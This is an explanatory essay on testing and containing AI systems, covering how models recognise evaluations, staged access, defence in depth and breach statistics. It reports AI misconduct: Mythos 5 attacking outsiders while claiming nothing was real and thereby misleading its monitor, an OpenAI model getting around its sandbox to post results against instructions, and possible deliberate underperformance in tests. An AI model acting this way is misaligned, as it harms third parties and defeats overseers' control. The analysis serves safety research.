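The largest recent comparison is *EvalDetectBench* (2026), by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues. They collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 76%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 89%.

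Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how often a model would recognise a test without being asked, since the question itself suggests that it might be in one. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's traffic.

The newest figures, from November 2026, come from AISI's 100 simulated exercises and from *SayDo*. Unless otherwise marked in the table, they count what models wrote in their reasoning without being asked.

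| What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 suspects a test of its conduct | 2% |
| Mythos 5 identifies a test of its conduct when asked afterwards | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra states that the results of its commands are fabricated | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol states the same | 24% |
| Each of the other six models states the same | Under 10% |
| Models suspect a test when answering a single request about a hazardous robot task | 19% |
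| Models suspect a test when controlling the robot step by step | 6% |

In the first two rows, the rate for the same model on the same exercises is 2% or 45%, depending on the method. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the unprompted rates are lower limits. Researchers also often can't see the reasoning. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), this analysis covers only some of the models because the others returned summaries or no reasoning. The two robot figures come mostly from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partly because the GPT models rarely returned any reasoning.

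How often a model mentions being tested during an evaluation is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in evaluations as in ordinary traffic, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards.

Another method looks inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos Preview showed such signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests. Most outside evaluators can't use this method because they lack access to the model's internals.

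Connecting a test to the internet would not stop models from recognising it. Many of the tests in *EvalDetectBench* are ordinary sets of questions, for which a network connection makes no difference, and models still recognise them easily. Isolation adds further clues, such as missing websites and faulty imitations of real services.

These clues matter less for simple systems. Research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size. A program trained only on video games has learned nothing about tests, so its testers mostly need to consider what it could reach outside isolation that it couldn't reach during the test.

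### Ability and conduct

A sealed test is good at showing that a system can do something. If a system takes over a simulated network offline, it has that skill, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks a skill, since it may have lacked a tool it would have outside, or underperformed on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is unlikely in a system that can't tell it is being tested.

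A sealed test is much worse at showing what a system will do after release. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its conduct roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may exist only because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, but little in the earlier assessment suggested a difference that large.

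Anthropic's newer models attempted the attack much less often in the same simulations. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have improved or have become better at spotting the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

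Bad behavior in a sealed test is more informative than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model wrote that its environment was simulated, because models also write this about real environments.

Sealed tests can also compare two versions of the same setup. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often and added a sentence to its instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Its most serious attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The drop is good evidence that clear instructions help, though neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would make such attacks outside the sealed test.

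The system's configuration also limits what a test can show. In August 2026 OpenAI pointed out that external cybersecurity tests with lowered safeguards don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves. To learn that, a laboratory has to test the public version with its safeguards on.

### What a stored copy of the web leaves out

A stored copy of the web makes an isolated test more realistic by giving the system pages to visit. It is enough for tasks that only involve reading, such as answering a question from public documents, but much less useful for tasks that change something, because a saved page can't open an account or send a reply.

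Most obviously, a test in isolation leaves out other people. In AISI's July runs, the maintainer read the code, objected and refused it, and the agent's most revealing behavior came in response. AISI's simulations fill this gap by having a language model play the maintainer and the websites, but the model makes mistakes. Souly and colleagues gave it tools for calculations it often got wrong, and let it go back and correct a reply when the system under test detected an error. Astra still found a real bug in one simulated web page.

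A stored copy also can't show what happens after the system acts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post results on a public website, so the model spent about an hour getting around its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. A stored copy of the contest could have recorded the forbidden post, but not how quickly the method spread.

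Models may also suspect that they are using a stored copy of an online resource. Mythos 5 considered whether its package registry might be a local mirror. This doesn't necessarily spoil the test, since ordinary companies use mirrors too, but a saved copy of the web with nothing after a certain date would be a stronger clue that the model is being tested.

### Widening access in stages

Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in general AI, objects to isolation because he thinks early general AI should develop through interaction with people. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt recommend giving such systems rich ethical instruction suited to their stage of development, and keeping people closely involved while the systems begin to improve themselves. On this view, a sealed laboratory may prevent a system from acquiring the values that would make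 it safe to release.

This is a good argument against raising a system in complete solitude, particularly one that learns mainly from experience. It is less persuasive for today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone tests them. Mythos 5 also shows the risk of relying on conversation, since it could say that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. A teacher who only talked to the system might never notice that it behaved worse on those tasks.

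A system isolated from networks could still work with a few trained staff or volunteers in a sealed room for months. The laboratory could then widen access in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide whether to begin the next. A cautious order might be a disconnected machine, a stored copy of the web, simulated people, a narrow live connection that staff watch constantly, and finally ordinary use by a small group.

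OpenAI has followed part of this approach. A few employees used the model from the contest under monitoring and found kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged those still missed to be minor. A replay is an imperfect check because the model may not try the same thing twice and OpenAI can't rebuild the original conditions exactly.

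OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff linked their own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Introducing one use of a model in careful stages gives little protection if another team is testing a similar model with fewer controls. OpenAI also resumed research in steps after the breach, starting with a limited and more secure way for models to run code. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access instead of granting it by default.

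When isolation is relaxed in stages, good conduct at one stage is imperfect evidence about conduct at the next, because each stage gives the system something it didn't have before. For example, a system that behaves well with a stored copy of the web may behave differently on the real one. Small steps reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it, so staff need to watch most closely just after each change and be ready to go back a stage.

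Each stage also needs enough runs. If a system misbehaves in 1% of runs, a stage of 43 runs, the number Mythos 5 had at AISI, has about a 65% chance of showing nothing wrong. It takes about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result applies only to the conditions of that stage. The laboratory should demand the most evidence before the first stage that lets the system send anything out, because staff can't recall a copy of the system that gets out before they cut the connection.

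## How far several barriers and fewer runs lower the risk

No single precaution is reliable enough, so a careful laboratory combines several and can also run the system fewer times. Turchin's design does both. The calculated risk then looks very low if failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but failures in AI testing often aren't independent.

### The nuclear model

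Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that the failure of one doesn't by itself cause a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it as overlapping provisions that correct a failure before it harms anyone. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses five levels, which NEI Magazine lists as running from preventing abnormal operation to limiting the harm from released radiation. Turchin uses four levels.

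| Level | In a nuclear plant | In Turchin's AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel and physics that keep a runaway reaction small | A system that halts or reports an error when something goes wrong |
| Limits and shut-off | Detectors that drop emergency rods into the core | Limits on self-improvement, with automatic cut-offs |
| Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | A sealed container with no outside connection |
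| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Antivirus signatures, data designed to halt an escaped system, or a second AI to stop it |

The comparison holds well for cases where levels are missing. According to Turchin, Chernobyl had no containment building, its emergency rods briefly sped up the reaction, and its emergency generators were off. The accident also happened during a test that simulated an accident. AI developers take a similar risk when they switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did in 2026. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks its test models made. Without those safeguards, the tests depended mainly on isolation, which a wrong setting had removed.

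The comparison with nuclear safety holds less well for measures outside the facility. Radioactive contamination thins out with distance, but an escaped AI could gain resources as it spreads. Turchin himself thinks a second AI would have little chance of catching the escaped one.

The biggest difference from a reactor is that an AI system can search for weak points in its own containment. Protecting a nuclear site against intruders is a closer comparison, and there the layers depend on each other. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that fences and sensors only detect or delay an intruder, so they also need a response. A fence that delays an intruder for ten minutes is useless if the guards take twenty to arrive. OpenAI's alarm in September went off within twelve minutes, but the model carried on for more than two hours. If an alarm catches 99% of escapes and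 staff stop half of those in time, the two together stop about half of all escapes.

### Multiplying three barriers

Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, each of which fails in 1 run out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 1 run in 1,000 also has a fault that disables all three barriers, such as a leaked administrator password. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of a breach becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 1,000. The shared fault accounts for 99.9% of that risk, so a fourth barrier that opens with the same password would barely reduce it. Making the leak half as likely would almost halve the risk.

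The result depends far more on such assumptions than on the number of barriers.

| Assumption about the three barriers | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently in 1 run out of 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same, plus a shared fault in 1 run out of 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All three always fail together, in 1 run out of 100 | 1 in 100 |
| There is a 10% chance that the system is strong enough to beat each barrier half the time | About 1 in 80 |
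| The system can try each barrier 100 times, with a 1% chance per try | About 1 in 4 |

The 1-in-80 case is a version of an objection that Turchin attributes to Yudkowsky. Whether a system gets past each barrier depends on how capable it is, so a system that can beat one barrier can probably beat the next. A laboratory that doesn't yet know what its system can do has this problem with every barrier.

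In the last row, the system keeps its progress and nothing interrupts it. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a reliable alarm ended the run at the first failed attempt, the system would have to get past each of the three barriers on its first try, and its chance of escaping would return to one in a million. An automatic stop can therefore reduce the risk more than another barrier would.

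Turchin knows these objections but still multiplies the failure probabilities together. He calculates that if four layers each fail 1 time in 10, all four will fail together 1 time in 10,000. He also supposes that about thirty containment measures each have a 90% chance of failing, which puts the chance that they all fail at about 4%. That number is hard to believe, because many of the thirty would probably stop the same weak systems and fail against the same strong one. Turchin adds that the overall risk depends on how capable the system is and how often people use it.

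### Evidence that barriers fail together

An accident involving a nuclear bomb is an example of common-cause failure. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Two became ineffective when the aircraft carrying it broke up, and the fall disengaged a third.

Software written by separate authors also tends to fail in the same places. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents worked from one specification and used three programming languages. When the 48 acceptable versions were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous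 parts of the specification.

Having three versions vote on each answer still cut average failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. A laboratory can likewise expect extra barriers to reduce risk by a worthwhile amount, but by far less than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of making AI systems behave well. If ten methods each fail 1 time in 10, they would all fail once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures were perfectly correlated. Based on the literature rather than experiments, they concluded that the three cheapest methods shared five of the seven weaknesses they considered. They argue that researchers should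 often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

The same reasoning applies to containers. Suppose one sandbox fails in 1% of runs and a second fails in only 0.5%. If half of the second sandbox's failures come from a flaw in code that both use, the pair still fails in about 0.25% of runs. Replacing the second sandbox with an independent barrier that fails in 5% of runs would lower the total to 0.05%, making the laboratory five times safer even though the barrier fails ten times as often as the sandbox it replaces.

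Using one AI to monitor another is a doubtful way to add an independent barrier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model excused its attack by claiming that nothing was real, and the same mistaken claim misled the monitor, which was itself based on a Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning. Monitors that see only a system's actions would avoid this fault, but they would miss plans that appear only in its reasoning.

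### Running the system fewer times

If each use has the same chance *p* of disaster, and uses are independent, the chance of no disaster in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Turchin considers a question-answering system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error per question. The chance of no disaster is about 90% over 1,000 questions and about 37% over 10,000.

He contrasts this with a self-driving car, which makes decisions constantly. By his estimate, the car may make no more than about one fatal error in 3 billion seconds of driving. Someone who needs only 1,000 answers can accept a much less reliable system, and Turchin thinks a combination of fragile precautions could be reliable enough.

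Turchin also suggests running a general system once to write a narrow program, which can then do repetitive work such as searching for new drugs every day. This cuts the number of dangerous runs but moves some of the risk into the program, which may run millions of times outside the laboratory. People must therefore check the program thoroughly, which is realistic only if it is simple enough for them to understand.

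The formula assumes that every run brings a new chance of failure, but some faults persist from one run to the next. If each run has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of an open connection, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one. If the 1 in 1,000 chance is instead that somebody wired the laboratory wrongly at the start, it stays the same however many runs follow, but wrong wiring would expose every run. Limiting runs does little to prevent a persistent fault, though it limits how much happens before somebody finds it, so checking the connection before each run helps more.

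### What a clean record proves

It takes 300 runs without a breach to be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1%, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a breach would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other numbers of clean runs, the upper limit on the breach rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

By this rule, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Testing each of three barriers separately takes far fewer. With 300 clean tests of each, or 900 in all, a laboratory could estimate that each barrier fails less than 1% of the time and multiply the results to get one in a million. But those tests don't measure how often a fault disables all three together. Showing that such faults occur in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 would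 take about 3,000 clean runs of the whole arrangement.

A laboratory that plans only 1,000 uses can't establish a 1 in 10,000 disaster rate by watching those uses, which is a problem for the limited-use argument. If the rate was 1 in 10,000 and the laboratory ran the real system 30,000 times to measure it, it would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster. It is safer to test the container by attacking it with ordinary hacking tools or a well-understood weaker system, although a stronger system may find a way out that these miss.

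Monitors may also miss a breach. If they catch only half of all breaches, 300 runs without a detected breach support a breach rate below about 2% instead of 1%. Anthropic's earliest known breach went unnoticed for about seven months, during which the runs involved would have counted as clean.

### Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Three incidents occurred, involving six runs in total. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, with about 1 in 23,500 runs involved.

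The later, wider search shows the problem with this division. Including the fourth incident, the same calculation gives seven affected runs in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate is almost 3,000 times lower than in July because Anthropic had added a huge number of records, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, not because Claude had become that much safer.

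A useful rate would count only runs that had an open connection, but Anthropic's total isn't limited to those runs. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, for example, six affected runs would mean a rate of 0.6%, about 140 times the rate across all runs.

The four incidents weren't independent either, because they all happened in exercises from the same outside partner, with the connection wrongly left open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That description fits the open connection, which is closer to one failure than to four, but the models differed in what they did with it.

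The rate was very different in AISI's live-internet exercise, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Safer models can't fully explain the difference, because Mythos 5 appears in both sets of incidents. One reason is that AISI gave every run internet access. The 122 runs also weren't separate trials, because later agents reused accounts from earlier ones.

An average over several models is also misleading. At AISI, 21% of Mythos 5's runs were affected, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of the other five models'. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, but the gaps between models are large. Kumari, in *Anthropic's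 Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a similar gap when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models in 0–13%.

A new model may be better behaved than the old one but also better at escaping, so the old model's record could overstate or understate the risk. A laboratory should keep separate counts for each model and set-up, and restart them when either changes substantially.

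### Whether limiting runs is still practical

The 1,000 uses in Turchin's example are very few by current standards. The table applies his formula to Anthropic's totals, as if every run or transcript carried the same independent risk.

| Number of uses | Chance of no disaster at 1 in 10,000 per use | Rate needed for a 90% chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | About 1 in 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 37% | About 1 in 95,000 |
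| 141,006 | Less than 1 in a million | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million | Practically zero | About 1 in 4.6 billion |

The last figure is stricter than the standard Turchin set for a self-driving car, although limited use was supposed to make such reliability unnecessary.

The table exaggerates the danger in one way, because most of those transcripts came from tasks that were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a single run can contain many opportunities for error. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and in one of them Opus 4.7 first found an outside system at its 1,816th action. If every action carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, a run of 1,816 actions would have about a 17% chance of causing one. Labs that limit the number of runs therefore also need to limit their length.

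A cap of 1,000 runs is no longer practical for a large developer, because reinforcement learning depends on a model practising a great many tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. A small laboratory can still keep to the cap. Someone testing a prehuman system on one machine could learn a fair amount from 300 runs and then stop.

Large developers can still limit their most dangerous runs, such as those that combine hacking tasks, disabled safeguards and a live connection. AISI's stricter rule on internet access should reduce the number of these runs. Cutting 1,000 runs to 100 lowers the risk about tenfold if the runs fail independently, while adding an independent barrier that fails 1% of the time lowers it a hundredfold. But a laboratory can only estimate how independent its barriers are, whereas it can count its runs exactly.

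After one breach, a laboratory should also halt every run with the same set-up, because the other runs probably share the fault.
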